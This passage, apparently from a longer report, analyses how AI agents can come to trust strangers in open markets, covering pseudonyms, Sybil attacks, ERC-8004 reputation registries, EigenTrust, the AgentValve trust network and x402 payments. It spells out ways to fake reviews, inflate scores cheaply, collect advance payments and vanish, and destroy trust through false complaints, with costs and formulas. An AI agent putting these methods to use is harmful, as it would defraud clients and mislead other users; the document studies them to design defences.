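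Even a perfect record doesn't by itself change what either side earns. A provider that signs a promise, takes $10 and sends nothing still has $10 instead of the $4 it would have earned by working. If the signed promise lets the client recover its money with probability *p*, cheating earns the provider 10(1 − *p*) dollars on average, so working earns at least as much when *p* is 0.6 or more. For *p* to be that high, a court, a marketplace or someone else with power over the provider has to act on the evidence, and making the claim has to cost the client less than the $10 it would recover.

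### Three meanings of "the same agent"

When a client asks whether it is dealing with the same agent as last month, it may mean any of three things.

A client can easily check whether an agent controls the same key as before. The client sends a random number it has never used, and the agent signs it. An eavesdropper can't pass the test with an old signature, because the number is new.

The client may instead want to know whether the same principal is still responsible for what the agent does. Checking this takes outside evidence, such as a link from the company's website or a statement from someone who has checked the company's documents.

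Or it may want to know whether the agent will behave as it did before. Behaviour is continuous in this sense if the agent would do the same jobs about as well as it did when it earned its record.

Each meaning of "the same agent" supports a different part of the case for trusting a stranger. A client that has decided not to deal with a cheat again needs the key to recognise the cheat if it returns. Someone who wants to sue needs to identify the principal. A client that pays first because nineteen of the last twenty jobs went well is relying on the agent behaving as it did before. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) similarly distinguishes protocol identity, which a key or registry entry provides, from economic identity, which involves someone who bears the consequences. It notes that ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard for registering agents, provides only protocol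 identity.

The three can come apart in practice:

| What happens | Same key? | Same principal? | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider swaps its model overnight | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| A thousand copies share one key | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first |
| A thousand copies each have a new key | No | Yes | Yes, at first |
| The owner sells the key | Yes | No | Unknown |
| The owner replaces a stolen key | No | Yes | Yes |

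A provider might swap its model to save money, or the company that supplies the model might change it without telling anyone. The client can't see the change, because A2A doesn't reveal which model an agent uses, and the version number on the card is whatever the provider writes there. An average rating is slow to show the change. If an agent does 200 good jobs and then ten bad ones, its success rate is still 95 percent. A client that looked only at the last ten jobs would notice at once, but it would have much less evidence about agents that hadn't changed.

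Copies that share one key share one record, and clients can't tell which copy they are dealing with. This lets a provider cheat many clients at once. Suppose an established provider normally does one $10 job at a time and δ, the chance of each further deal, is 0.9. It expects $36 of profit from later jobs. Cheating on one job saves only the $6 the work would cost, so the provider does better by being honest. But if its copies accept seven advance payments in the same minute, cheating on all of them saves $42, more than the $36 of future profit. Each client sees only its own payment and may have judged correctly that the provider wouldn't give up its reputation to save $6.

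A thousand copies of the same agent, each with its own key, look like unrelated agents. If one copy invents prices, the others probably would too, but clients can't tell which other agents are copies of it.

Someone who buys an agent's identity gets its good record without having done the work. If the sale consists of handing over a private key, the seller can keep a copy and go on signing as the agent. Smart contracts are better because they can transfer control publicly and permanently, and a cautious client can then treat the agent as new. Allowing sales can also encourage honesty. An owner who plans to retire would otherwise have no reason to be honest in the last few jobs, but a buyer will pay more for a clean record.

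### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

If clients share a list of keys whose owners have cheated, the list deters nobody unless clients also treat unknown keys worse than established ones, because a cheater can create a new key for free.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), on which Gatta and colleagues build. In their model, members of a large population meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Players can change their names for free and sometimes defect by mistake. Friedman and Resnick showed that much cooperation survives if established players treat newcomers badly for a while, because nobody then wants to become a newcomer again. They also proved that no other stable pattern of behaviour produces significantly more cooperation. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, because nobody can tell them apart from cheats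 who have returned under new names.

In a simple version for the cleaning market, every new provider would do one $10 job for free. An established provider that stays honest earns 4 now and 4δ from the next deal. If it cheats, it gets 10 now but has to do the next job unpaid under a new key, which costs it 6δ. After that, its position is the same whether or not it cheated. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable as cheating if 4 + 4δ ≥ 10 − 6δ, or δ ≥ 0.6.

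That is the same threshold as for repeated dealing between two partners, but it is much easier to meet because δ is now the chance of another deal with any client, not just the same one. The free job is worth doing only if the newcomer also meets this threshold, so an agent that exists for a single job never gets started. Clients can also exploit the custom by taking free jobs from one newcomer after another and never hiring any of them.

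The free job also makes used identities worth buying. With δ at 0.9, an established provider expects to earn $40 in total and a newcomer $30, so an honest newcomer would pay up to $10 for an established key. A cheat that could collect two advance payments before anyone noticed would pay up to $20.

### Many identities at the same time

A cheat can also use many new keys at once. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in a 2002 paper of that title, and showed that strangers can do little about it by themselves.

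A client can test whether fifty providers are separate parties by sending each of them, at the same time, a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute to solve, and demanding all the answers within that minute. A cheat with one laptop will fail, but a cheat with fifty times as much computing power can still pass as fifty parties, which is called a Sybil attack. If the client sends the puzzles at different times, one laptop can solve them all. The client could also ask identities it has already accepted to vouch for new ones, but that fails if the cheat controls enough of them. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

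A single agent can create many identities, which undermines any method that counts participants. Fair exchange is possible within a group if fewer than a third of its members are dishonest, but a cheat can exceed that limit by filling the group with its own identities. Similarly, fifty good reviews may all come from the provider under review. Public blockchains address the problem by giving validators influence in proportion to the computing power or money they commit, so a thousand identities have no more influence than one with the same total resources. A client choosing a data cleaner can't easily do the same, because the money an agent commits is weak evidence that it can clean data.

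### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

In the free-job example, an established provider always had one job at a time. In reality a good reputation brings in more business, which gives the provider more to lose but also more to steal. Gatta and colleagues built a model to find out which effect is stronger.

In the model, an agent's reputation has a level (how well clients rate the agent) and a maturity (how much evidence supports the rating). Together these determine the volume of business clients entrust to the agent. In each period, an honest agent earns a fee *f* on every dollar of that volume and pays for the quality of its work. A dishonest agent takes a share θ (theta) of the volume, pays a cost to re-enter the market and starts again with a damaged or empty record. The weight of future earnings, β (beta), has the same role as δ above.

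When reputation changes slowly and agents post no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if θ is greater than *f*/(1 − β), and makes the agent more reliable if θ is smaller. Here θ is the share of each dollar a cheat can take, *f* is the fee an honest agent earns per dollar each period, and β is the discount factor. The formula *f*/(1 − β) gives what the agent would earn on a dollar of business by staying honest forever. In the paper's standard case, θ is 70 cents and *f* is 6 cents. If β is 0.9, the fees add up to 60 cents, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. If β is 0.95, they add up to $1.20, so it makes the agent more reliable.

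Under the paper's formula, with β at 0.9 and the standard costs of starting again, honesty is more profitable as long as the agent handles less than about 45 percent of the largest possible volume. Above that, it does better to take the money and disappear. A client that picks the agent with the best record may therefore pick the one with the strongest reason to cheat.

The cleaning job is much safer than this case. A cheat can take the whole dollar, while honest work earns 40 cents of it after costs, so the same condition gives the familiar threshold of 0.6. The danger is greatest when an agent handles far more money than it earns, as in the earlier job, where the client hands over $1,000 of capital and pays a $10 fee.

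Gatta and colleagues also solved the model by computer for cases where reputation changes faster. Cheating was generally attractive in fewer situations when the cheat lost its whole record than when it kept part of it. This favours systems that firmly tie misconduct to the identity the agent used.

Deposits also usually helped. In the standard case with β at 0.9, the formula implies that a deposit of a tenth of the volume removes the temptation to cheat at every level of reputation, if locking up a dollar costs the agent 3 cents per period. But deposits also made honest business less profitable, so honest agents put less effort into quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating.

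These results come from a model of a calculating agent with invented parameters, and the paper does not test them on a real market. The model also assumes that ratings are genuine, so it leaves out Sybil identities. These would let a cheat rebuild a reputation faster, which would make cheating more attractive than it is in the model.

### Making identities harder to replace

The most direct remedy is an entry fee, which makes a new key expensive. In the cleaning market, the fee would have to be at least $10. If it were lower, someone who can't clean data could pay it, collect one advance payment and return under a new key, making a profit each time. An honest provider earns $4 per deal, so it would need two and a half deals to recover a $10 fee. Friedman and Resnick also found that a fee lets clients trust newcomers but keeps out honest people who expect to earn little.

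If clients pay in ten instalments, a thief gets only $1 before the client stops paying, so a $1 fee is enough to make theft with disposable keys unprofitable. An honest provider recovers the fee after two and a half batches. The low fee is less useful against Sybil identities, because a thousand of them would cost $1,000 instead of $10,000. No fee restrains a provider that has already paid it and does not intend to return. Somebody also has to collect the fee, or at least verify that the provider has paid it.

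Clients could instead insist on a verified principal. If a verifier has confirmed that the Lisbon company is responsible for a key, the company can't escape its record by changing keys, and the prospect of future business gives it a reason to deal honestly even if each of its agents exists for only a few minutes. The verifier becomes an intermediary that both sides must trust, although it needn't handle messages or money. Verification also excludes people without the required documents, and it may not stop a determined cheat in places where setting up a new company is cheap.

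Requiring proof of identity can also reduce the client's privacy. If the Chicago firm has to prove who it is for each purchase, every provider learns what it is researching. Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to reduce this problem. An issuer checks that a person hasn't applied before and then signs a pseudonym it can't see, using a method called a blind signature. The person gets exactly one pseudonym for a given market, and even the issuer can't tell whose it is. The drawback is that nobody can get a replacement, so a provider whose key a thief has used to cheat clients couldn't simply start again.

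Hardware attestation can show that an agent still runs the software that earned its record, which neither a fee nor a verified principal can show. Some processors produce a report of the exact software they have loaded, signed with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A client can compare today's report with last month's to see whether the software has changed. Gatta and colleagues regard such evidence as a complement to reputation, because it can make cheating harder to carry out and easier to detect.

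Attestation covers only what runs on that processor, so if the Lisbon agent sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, the client can't tell from the report whether that model has changed. The same software can also behave differently with different instructions or data. Clients must trust the chip's manufacturer, and a provider without suitable hardware can't take part. Every legitimate update changes the report, so the client has to decide how much of the old record still counts. It could keep the record but pay in small instalments until the new version has done a few jobs.

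## Reputation on a public ledger, and how to limit the harm from fake identities

The Chicago client may never meet the same data cleaner twice, but other clients will have hired it. If they all published ratings that everyone could read and nobody could delete, a provider that cheated one client would risk losing business from the others.

ERC-8004 is the most prominent attempt to keep such a record without a company in charge. Its registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By October, markets on blockchains had more than 550,000 registered agent identities (Zhang, Luo and Kate, *AgentValve*, 2026).

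### What the three registries contain

Each registry is a smart contract, normally with one shared copy per blockchain. The deployed contracts differ in places from the text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the deployed version in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token. The number, the registry's address and the blockchain's identifier together form a unique name for the agent. Whoever owns the token controls the agent, and can sell it or let others manage it. The blockchain also stores an address for payments, which is initially the owner's. Changing this address requires a signature from the new one. Selling the token erases the payment address, so customers don't keep paying the previous owner.

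The blockchain holds only a link to a registration file, which contains most of what a client wants to know. The file gives the agent's name, a description, an image and a list of services, such as the address of its A2A card. It can also include the agent's registrations on other blockchains, whether it accepts x402 payments and the kinds of evidence it offers for its trustworthiness. If that last field is empty, the agent uses the registry only for discovery. The registry doesn't check any of these statements and, according to Ethereum's text, can't guarantee that an advertised service works or is harmless.

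Each feedback record in the Reputation Registry consists of a number, the position of its decimal point, up to two labels called tags, and a mark that shows whether the reviewer has withdrawn the feedback. The number can measure anything. In SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, for example, 99.77 percent uptime is recorded as 9977 with two decimal places. The reviewer can add the address of the service, a link to a longer report and a hash of that report. These appear in the transaction's public log, where people can read them but other smart contracts can't. The report may include proof of payment or the ID of an A2A task, but the standard requires neither.

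Any account can rate an agent, except the agent's owner and authorised operators. Reviewers can withdraw their feedback, but the record stays visible. Anyone can attach a reply, for instance to show that the provider gave a refund. There is no official score. The contract can average an agent's ratings, but only across a list of reviewers that the reader supplies, so each reader must decide which reviewers to trust.

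Many readers will leave that decision to a website. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) describes an explorer that counts only certain tags with values from 0 to 100 and gives less weight to accounts with little history. Another site could apply different rules to the same records and rank the agents differently.

The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner names a validator and supplies a hash and a link to the input and output. The validator might repeat the computation or check a cryptographic proof. It replies with a number from 0 to 100 and can link to its evidence. Because the owner picks the validator, a client needs a separate reason to trust the answer, and the standard leaves payment and penalties for validators to others. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of the registry on the main networks by mid-May. The official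 contracts that 0G Labs (2026) announced on its own blockchain in July still included only the identity and reputation registries.

The rules on feedback have loosened. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required the provider to authorise each client to leave feedback when it accepted the job, and kept the ratings off the blockchain. The provider couldn't cancel this permission because, as the designers explained in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, it would have done so after every bad review. A later version put a score from 0 to 100 on the blockchain but kept the authorisation. The deployed contracts have neither the authorisation nor the limits on the score. Removing the authorisation opened the registry to attacks from people who had never been customers. It made less difference to self-praise, because a dishonest provider could always authorise fake clients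 of its own.

Quicknode (2026) still listed the standard as a draft in May. That month, in a later part of the *ERC-8004* discussion, developers proposed companion standards that would leave the registries unchanged.

### What people had registered by May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. Base is a cheaper network that the exchange Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. The three blockchains had 173,473 registered agents in total.

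| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
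| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the agents had a valid registration file that listed a service. The paper's abstract calls these services live, but the classification is based on what the file declares, so fewer of them may answer requests. On Ethereum, 53 percent of agents had no link to a file. Reserving a name before using it is legitimate, but most of these entries will probably stay empty, because nearly all owners who added a link later did so within a day. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but two standard texts accounted for 85 percent of the usable descriptions.

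Bulk registration explains part of this. On Ethereum, 48 percent of agents came from transactions that registered several at once, up to 182. Some of the largest registrants were platforms that create identities and hand them to users, which does not indicate fraud. But it makes the number of registrations a poor measure of how many agents are offering services.

### How one review can change a score

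The simplest score is the average of all an agent's ratings. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can move the average to τ with a single rating of (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to zero. The contract would have accepted this rating because it allows numbers up to 10³⁸, positive or negative.

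A reader can ignore ratings outside the range from 0 to 100. To raise an agent's average from *m* to τ, an attacker then has to add *n*(τ − *m*)/(100 − τ) ratings of 100, rounded up, where *n* is the number of ratings the agent already has. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten more to reach 90. But most agents have only a handful of ratings. Among ratings that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain could pass 90 with one extra rating of 100, and that between 68 and 88 percent of agents needed five or fewer.

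Faking a good score therefore typically costs as much as the fee for submitting one rating, which was about a quarter of a cent on Base. Agents there that had received traceable payments had taken in a median of 70 cents, 259 times as much. The attack is cheap by comparison, but 70 cents is also little to gain. The study didn't measure whether anyone lost money because of a false score.

Honest ratings are hard to average too, because reviewers use different scales. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100, so a 5 could be a top mark or a terrible one. All 2,946 records tagged "trade" on Base were zero. Other records gave revenue in dollars and averaged about 1,640.

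Little of the feedback came with evidence that the reviewer had ever been a customer. The share with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task was 98.7 percent on Ethereum, 99.3 percent on Base and 100 percent, after rounding, on BNB Smart Chain. Honest customers may not have attached proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2 percent had. This check misses reviewers who paid some other way, but they are unlikely to account for most of the remaining 93.8 percent.

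### How the study identified Sybils, and how it could be wrong

A new account needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, and someone has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer back to the account that first funded it, then to that account's own first funder, and so on. They treated reviewers with a common source as one group, even when the reviewers were on different blockchains.

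Accounts can share a first funder for innocent reasons. If two strangers buy currency from the same exchange and withdraw it to new accounts, the exchange may be the first funder of both. The researchers excluded smart contracts as funders, but exchanges often pay out from ordinary accounts. A platform that pays its users' first fees would create the same pattern, as would a monitoring firm that openly runs twenty accounts to test whether agents respond.

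The method can also miss Sybils. A careful cheat could fund each account through a separate exchange withdrawal, or use a smart contract, which the method excludes. By examining behaviour, the researchers found that one operator on Base had used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 never made another transaction.

Some large groups of reviewers also behave suspiciously. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 reviewers that wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all feedback on that blockchain, and 73 percent of those ratings were exactly 70. The ratings look automated, but they aren't clearly paid praise. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the flagged reviews typically raised an agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base. Some flagged reviewers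 may be crude rating programs with no stake in the result, but a client that counted them as independent customers would still be misled.

### What better rules could fix

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations. The registry should have one standard test of whether an agent is active, and directories should hide agents that fail it. Each tag should have a fixed unit and range. Scores should use a median or trimmed average instead of a plain average, and should limit each reviewer's contribution, since one reviewer on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. Feedback should refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Influencing a score should cost more when more money depends on it, for example by requiring a deposit that a dishonest reviewer can lose. The standard should also include a default filter that limits the influence of each funding source, however many accounts it has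 funded.

The first two would make the records easier to use and seem to have few drawbacks. A median would keep a single absurd rating from distorting the score, but it gives little protection when an agent has few reviews. If four honest clients have each given a provider 40, five fake ratings of 100 bring the median to 100. Posting those five ratings on Base would cost less than one and a half cents in fees.

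Requiring proof of payment would block reviews by people who never paid, but a provider can pay itself from another account and get most of the money back. One escrow service in the later discussion thread posts feedback automatically after each successful settlement, but a provider could also hire itself there. A deposit or a limit per funding source would make cheating more expensive, but a limit would also penalise honest reviewers who use the same exchange. The researchers have not built or tested any of these changes.

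### Why a single score for everyone is fragile

A more ambitious approach weights each review by the reviewer's own reputation, so that fifty unknown accounts count for less than one respected client. In 2003, Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina proposed EigenTrust, a well-known version for networks where strangers exchanged files.

In EigenTrust, each agent divides one unit of trust among the agents that have served it well. If *c*ᵢⱼ is the share that agent *i* gives to agent *j*, then *j*'s global score is *t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ, so an agent scores highly if agents with high scores trust it. The scores depend on one another, but a computer can find them by starting with equal scores and reapplying the formula until they stop changing.

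An agent's score equals the share of time a visitor would spend there while moving from agent to agent, choosing each next stop in proportion to how much the current agent trusts it. Dishonest agents can exploit this by forming a group whose members trust only each other, so that a visitor who enters the group never leaves. If honest agents give the group any trust at all, it eventually collects the whole score.

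EigenTrust deals with this by sending the visitor back, with a fixed probability at each step, to an agent that the designers trusted in advance. Suppose that probability is 10 percent and honest agents give 5 percent of their trust to the dishonest group. If *x* is the group's share of the total score, then *x* = 0.9[*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*)], so *x* ≈ 0.31. The group holds about 31 percent of all trust, however many identities it has, instead of the 100 percent it would hold if the visitor were never sent back. This is still about six times the share that honest agents chose to give it.

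A reputation function needs some agents trusted in advance to resist Sybils (fake identities). Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function can resist them unless it is trivial, for example because it gives everyone the same score. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and trusts no agent in advance, so that renaming the agents would leave their scores unchanged.

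In outline, the proof supposes that the Lisbon company has a higher score than a cheat. The cheat creates a fake copy of every agent in the market, including the Lisbon company, and makes the copies rate each other exactly as the real agents do. The network now has two identical halves. A symmetric function uses no information about which half is real, so it must give the fake Lisbon company the same score as the real one. Without doing any useful work, the cheat now controls an agent that ranks level with the company it used to rank below.

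A more sophisticated formula can't avoid this problem if it is still symmetric. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for combining ERC-8004 ratings from several blockchains, halves the quality part of an agent's score if the agent has only one review and gives it full weight at 1,024 reviews. This makes a few unrepresentative reviews matter less, but an attacker could post 1,024 fake reviews for about $2.76 at the median fee on Base.

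Asymmetric reputation functions can do better by starting from the client itself, or from a few agents it has good reason to trust, and measuring how much trust reaches a provider through the network. A fake copy of the whole market then receives no trust unless someone the client trusts has a link to it.

Even a perfectly accurate reputation score doesn't stop a provider from accepting many advance payments at once and cheating on all of them. Limiting the total loss requires each advance payment to reduce the amount that other clients can still trust the provider with.

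### Trust as credit that runs out

In a trust network, each link from one agent to another has a capacity, which is the amount of trust the first extends to the second. A client can pay a provider it doesn't know only if enough unused capacity leads from the client to the provider through their acquaintances. Capacity only determines whether the payment may go ahead, and the money goes directly from the client to the provider.

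Zhang and colleagues give an example in which one cheat controls a group of identities. Two links lead from honest agents into the group, each with a capacity of 10. Inside the group, the cheat can create as many identities as it likes and give the links between them a capacity of 1,000. But every payment from an honest client has to cross one of the two links from outside, so honest clients can never have more than 20 at risk in the group at once. If the amounts are in dollars and clients try to pay $5 each, four payments go through and the fifth fails, no matter how many identities the cheat has created or which of them are paid.

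This protection depends on the amounts. Another proposed Ethereum standard accepts an unknown party if every link on one path to it meets a minimum level of trust, so one link into the group that meets the minimum could admit every member for payments of any size.

Ansley Post, Vijit Shah and Alan Mislove applied the principle to online marketplaces in 2011 with Bazaar, a system that builds the network from earlier successful trades. It sets capacity aside while a trade is in progress and removes that capacity if the buyer reports fraud. They intended a central marketplace to run Bazaar. In AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues designed for agents, a smart contract does this instead.

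To make a payment, a client first needs a route through the network. Searching the whole network on a blockchain would be too expensive, so the client does it on its own computer or asks a search service. Nobody has to trust the service, because the contract checks the route and rejects it if a link is missing or full. Otherwise, the contract moves the money and reserves the same amount of capacity on the route in one step, so two clients can't rely on the same capacity at the same time.

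Suppose a client pays a provider $5 through one acquaintance. The contract reserves $5 on the link from client to acquaintance and $5 on the link from acquaintance to provider. What happens next depends on the client's feedback:

- Positive feedback frees the reserved capacity and adds $5 to a direct link from the client to the provider, so later payments may not need the acquaintance.
- Neutral feedback frees the capacity and changes nothing else. The same happens if the client gives no feedback before a deadline.
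- Negative feedback permanently removes the reserved $5 from both links.

The provider can rate the client too, but this has an effect only if the rating is negative and the provider has a link to the client. The contract then reduces that link by up to $5.

A client that gives negative feedback doesn't get its money back. The provider already has the $5, and the complaint only reduces what it can take from others. The acquaintance doesn't lose money either, but others can no longer send as much through its link to the provider.

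### What the limit leaves out

The limit of 20 applies at any one moment, and a dishonest provider can raise it by doing good work first. Suppose a newcomer to the cleaning market pays a $10 entry fee, and in return AgentValve gives it a first incoming link with a capacity of $10. If it immediately takes a $10 payment and does no work, it only breaks even. But if it does one honest job, it earns $4 after costs, gets its first link's capacity back and gains a second $10 link from the satisfied client. It can then take two $10 advance payments and vanish, $14 ahead. Providers therefore still need the prospect of future business as part of their reason to be honest.

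The limit also depends on clients noticing that a provider has cheated them. A client that receives a menu file full of invented prices may be pleased and leave positive feedback, which lets the provider take more money next time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can also repeat the fraud if clients don't recognise a failure before the deadline, because the capacity then becomes available again. A longer deadline gives clients more time to check, but it ties up capacity that honest agents could be using.

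Cheats can also pose as clients. They can buy from honest providers through honest acquaintances, then complain about good work to destroy trust between the agents on the route. AgentValve restricts this in two ways. First, for ordinary payments, a dishonest client needs a link into the honest part of the network. It can create one only by paying an honest provider and leaving positive feedback, and a false complaint uses up that link too. Second, the contract limits a route to *H* links. At least one of them must lead from the dishonest group into the honest part, so at most *H* − 1 can be between honest agents. Each dollar that cheats pay to honest agents can therefore destroy at most *H* − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents.

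With a maximum of six links, $10 of payments could destroy up to $50 of trust. The attack may cost the attackers much less than $10, because they receive real work for their money, and a provider might even refund them. Zhang and colleagues point out that their limit is based on the attacker's payments, not net loss. An attacker can also repeatedly make payments and withhold feedback, which blocks the capacity on each route until the deadline. Shorter routes limit how much each payment can block, but the paper leaves a full solution to later work.

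### Tests, refused payments and costs

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on a network of 1,055 agents derived from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026, and on larger artificial networks. They added up to 10,000 fake identities to dishonest groups. With AgentValve, the amount honest clients could lose stayed at the capacity of the links into each group. Under two simple policies that let clients pay more as a provider's total feedback grew, 10,000 fake identities multiplied the possible loss by 10,000. This difference follows almost directly from the rules of the three systems, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as designed.

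In the tests, false complaints on a specially built route destroyed 15 units of honest capacity for each unit paid, the theoretical maximum when routes can have up to 16 links. In the network built from Ethereum data, they destroyed an average of 3.6 units per unit paid with a maximum of eight links and about 3.1 with a maximum of 16, because some links further along the routes were too small to carry more.

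Such a system can also refuse honest payments. In a test of 100 payments between random agents in the Ethereum network, each of at most about $12 at the paper's exchange rate, 13 went through with single routes of up to two links. With up to eight routes of up to ten links each, 50 went through. The network didn't have enough capacity for 44 of the payments under any settings. Allowing longer routes also increases the damage from false complaints, since a maximum of ten links lets each dollar destroy up to nine.

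A denser network would help. In an artificial network with 8,192 agents and six outgoing links per agent, all 100 test payments succeeded with the more generous settings. In contrast, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that the network of real agents in the registry is sparse, because most feedback comes from ordinary accounts and agents rarely rate each other. Agents that hire the same partners repeatedly have less of a problem, because their direct links grow with each success. In the Ethereum data, 87 percent of transfers went to a recipient that the same payer had paid before.

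A payment over a direct link used 168,741 units of gas, about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. At the prices Zhang and colleagues assume, that costs between 4 and 21 cents, and positive feedback adds between 1 and 7 cents. This is affordable for a $10 job and tolerable for the $2 job. A payment over a single route of eight links costs between 11 and 56 cents. But blockchain fees vary widely, and at the much higher gas price assumed in *A402*, even the direct payment would cost $6.75, which is too much for a small job.

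### Where the first trust comes from

A new network has no successful trades from which to build links, so AgentValve starts with a set of agents that its designers assume to be honest. These agents receive the first outgoing links when the system starts, and all later trust derives from them. Each can have a budget for newcomers. A provider that wants a $10 link from a starting agent pays a nonrefundable $10 fee, and the contract grants the link automatically until the budget is used up. Creating a thousand identities doesn't help a cheat, because each dollar of link capacity costs a dollar in fees. A new client can make its first payment through a starting agent without having any links.

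That last rule is convenient, but it depends on the starting agents being honest. A dishonest starting agent could build up links to its accomplices by paying them and getting the money back, then let new clients pay those accomplices through it. The usual limit wouldn't protect these clients, because their first payments use none of their own capacity.

Someone must also choose the starting agents and set their budgets. These agents don't hold anyone's money or approve individual deals, so they have much less power than a bank or a marketplace. But clients and providers must accept these choices before they can trade, and the Sybil protection depends on how good the choices are.

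## Payment inside a web request

The x402 protocol, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025, attaches payment to the web request for a service, so the client doesn't need an account with the provider. The protocol's foundation launched in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

### From request to receipt

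Suppose the Lisbon agent sells the $10 cleaning job through x402. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The client sends an ordinary web request for the service.
2. The provider replies with the status code 402, "Payment Required", which web services had hardly used before. The reply gives the price, the token, the blockchain, the provider's receiving account and a deadline.
3. The client signs an authorisation to move exactly $10 to that account before the deadline, and repeats the request with the authorisation attached. The authorisation includes a number that the token's smart contract will accept only once.
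4. The provider passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and whether the client's account holds enough money. No money has moved yet.
5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. The $10 goes straight from the client's account to the provider's.
6. The provider returns the clean file with a receipt for the payment.

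The order of the last steps varies. In Polygon's *How it works*, a guide to x402 on another blockchain, the payment settles before the provider returns anything. Some providers deliver right after step 4 so that the client doesn't have to wait for the blockchain.

According to the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, the facilitator is optional and doesn't hold funds. It can't change the amount or the recipient, because the client's signature covers both. But it can refuse a payment, delay it, or report a payment that never happened. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) tested a provider that delivered after a facilitator falsely reported payment, and the provider went unpaid every time. A provider can avoid this by checking the blockchain itself. There are also few facilitators. Ling and colleagues found that one handled 64 percent of x402 payments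 on Base, so if it fails, much of the market stops.

### What each side can prove afterwards

The blockchain record shows that the client paid the provider $10, but not what for. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* points out that the signature covers the recipient, the amount and the period of validity, but not the service requested. Neither side can use this record to prove whether the file arrived.

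The receipt in step 6 only confirms the payment. A draft extension on the website of the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, would add cryptographic receipts that anyone could check offline. These would also confirm only the payment, not the quality of the file. The agents would still need a separate signed agreement to prove the terms and identify the file.

### Who carries the risk

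x402 doesn't remove the payment dilemma. The order in which the provider works, collects the money and delivers determines who is exposed. In the $10 job, the work costs the provider $6:

| Order | Provider's risk | Client's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Settle, work, deliver | None | $10 |
| Work, settle, deliver | $6 of work | $10 |
| Work, deliver, settle | $6 of work, and the client keeps the file | None, if the provider keeps to this order |

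A provider that delivers before settlement relies on a balance check that may be out of date. For example, a client could have $10 when the facilitator checks its balance but spend the money elsewhere before the facilitator submits the transfer.

If the provider settles before delivering, it can take the $10 and send nothing. Choosing a provider that advertises the last order in the table doesn't prevent this, because the client hands over a signed authorisation in step 3 under every order, and a dishonest provider can submit it immediately. Li and colleagues leave fully dishonest providers out of their analysis, so fixing every flaw they found would still not protect the client from one.

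As a reasonable compromise, the provider can do the work first but hold back the result until the payment settles. If the payment fails, the provider has wasted $6 of work, but the client gains nothing. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* recommends this order for AI services whose cost isn't known in advance. The drawback is that the client can't watch the answer appear word by word.

Small payments make the client's risk tolerable because the client can test a provider cheaply. Suppose it needs 100 data lookups, each costing one cent and worth 1.5 cents. It buys one and leaves if nothing useful arrives. A provider that stays honest gives the client a net gain of 50 cents over the 100 lookups, while a cheat costs it one cent, so trying a stranger is worthwhile if more than one provider in 51 is honest. For the single $10 job, with the same ratio of value to price, more than two in three must be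 honest. The lookup calculation assumes that the client can recognise a bad answer.

Large jobs leave time to confirm a payment. A blockchain may occasionally drop a recent transfer, but this becomes less likely as more blocks follow. For payments on Base, Li and colleagues recommend waiting for at least three blocks if the service is worth less than $1, and at least twelve if it is worth more than $10. In their tests with two-second blocks, these waits typically took 6 and 25 seconds. A 25-second delay hardly matters for an hour's work but is too long for a service that answers in half a second. Waiting protects only the provider, however, and the client's risk grows with the price.

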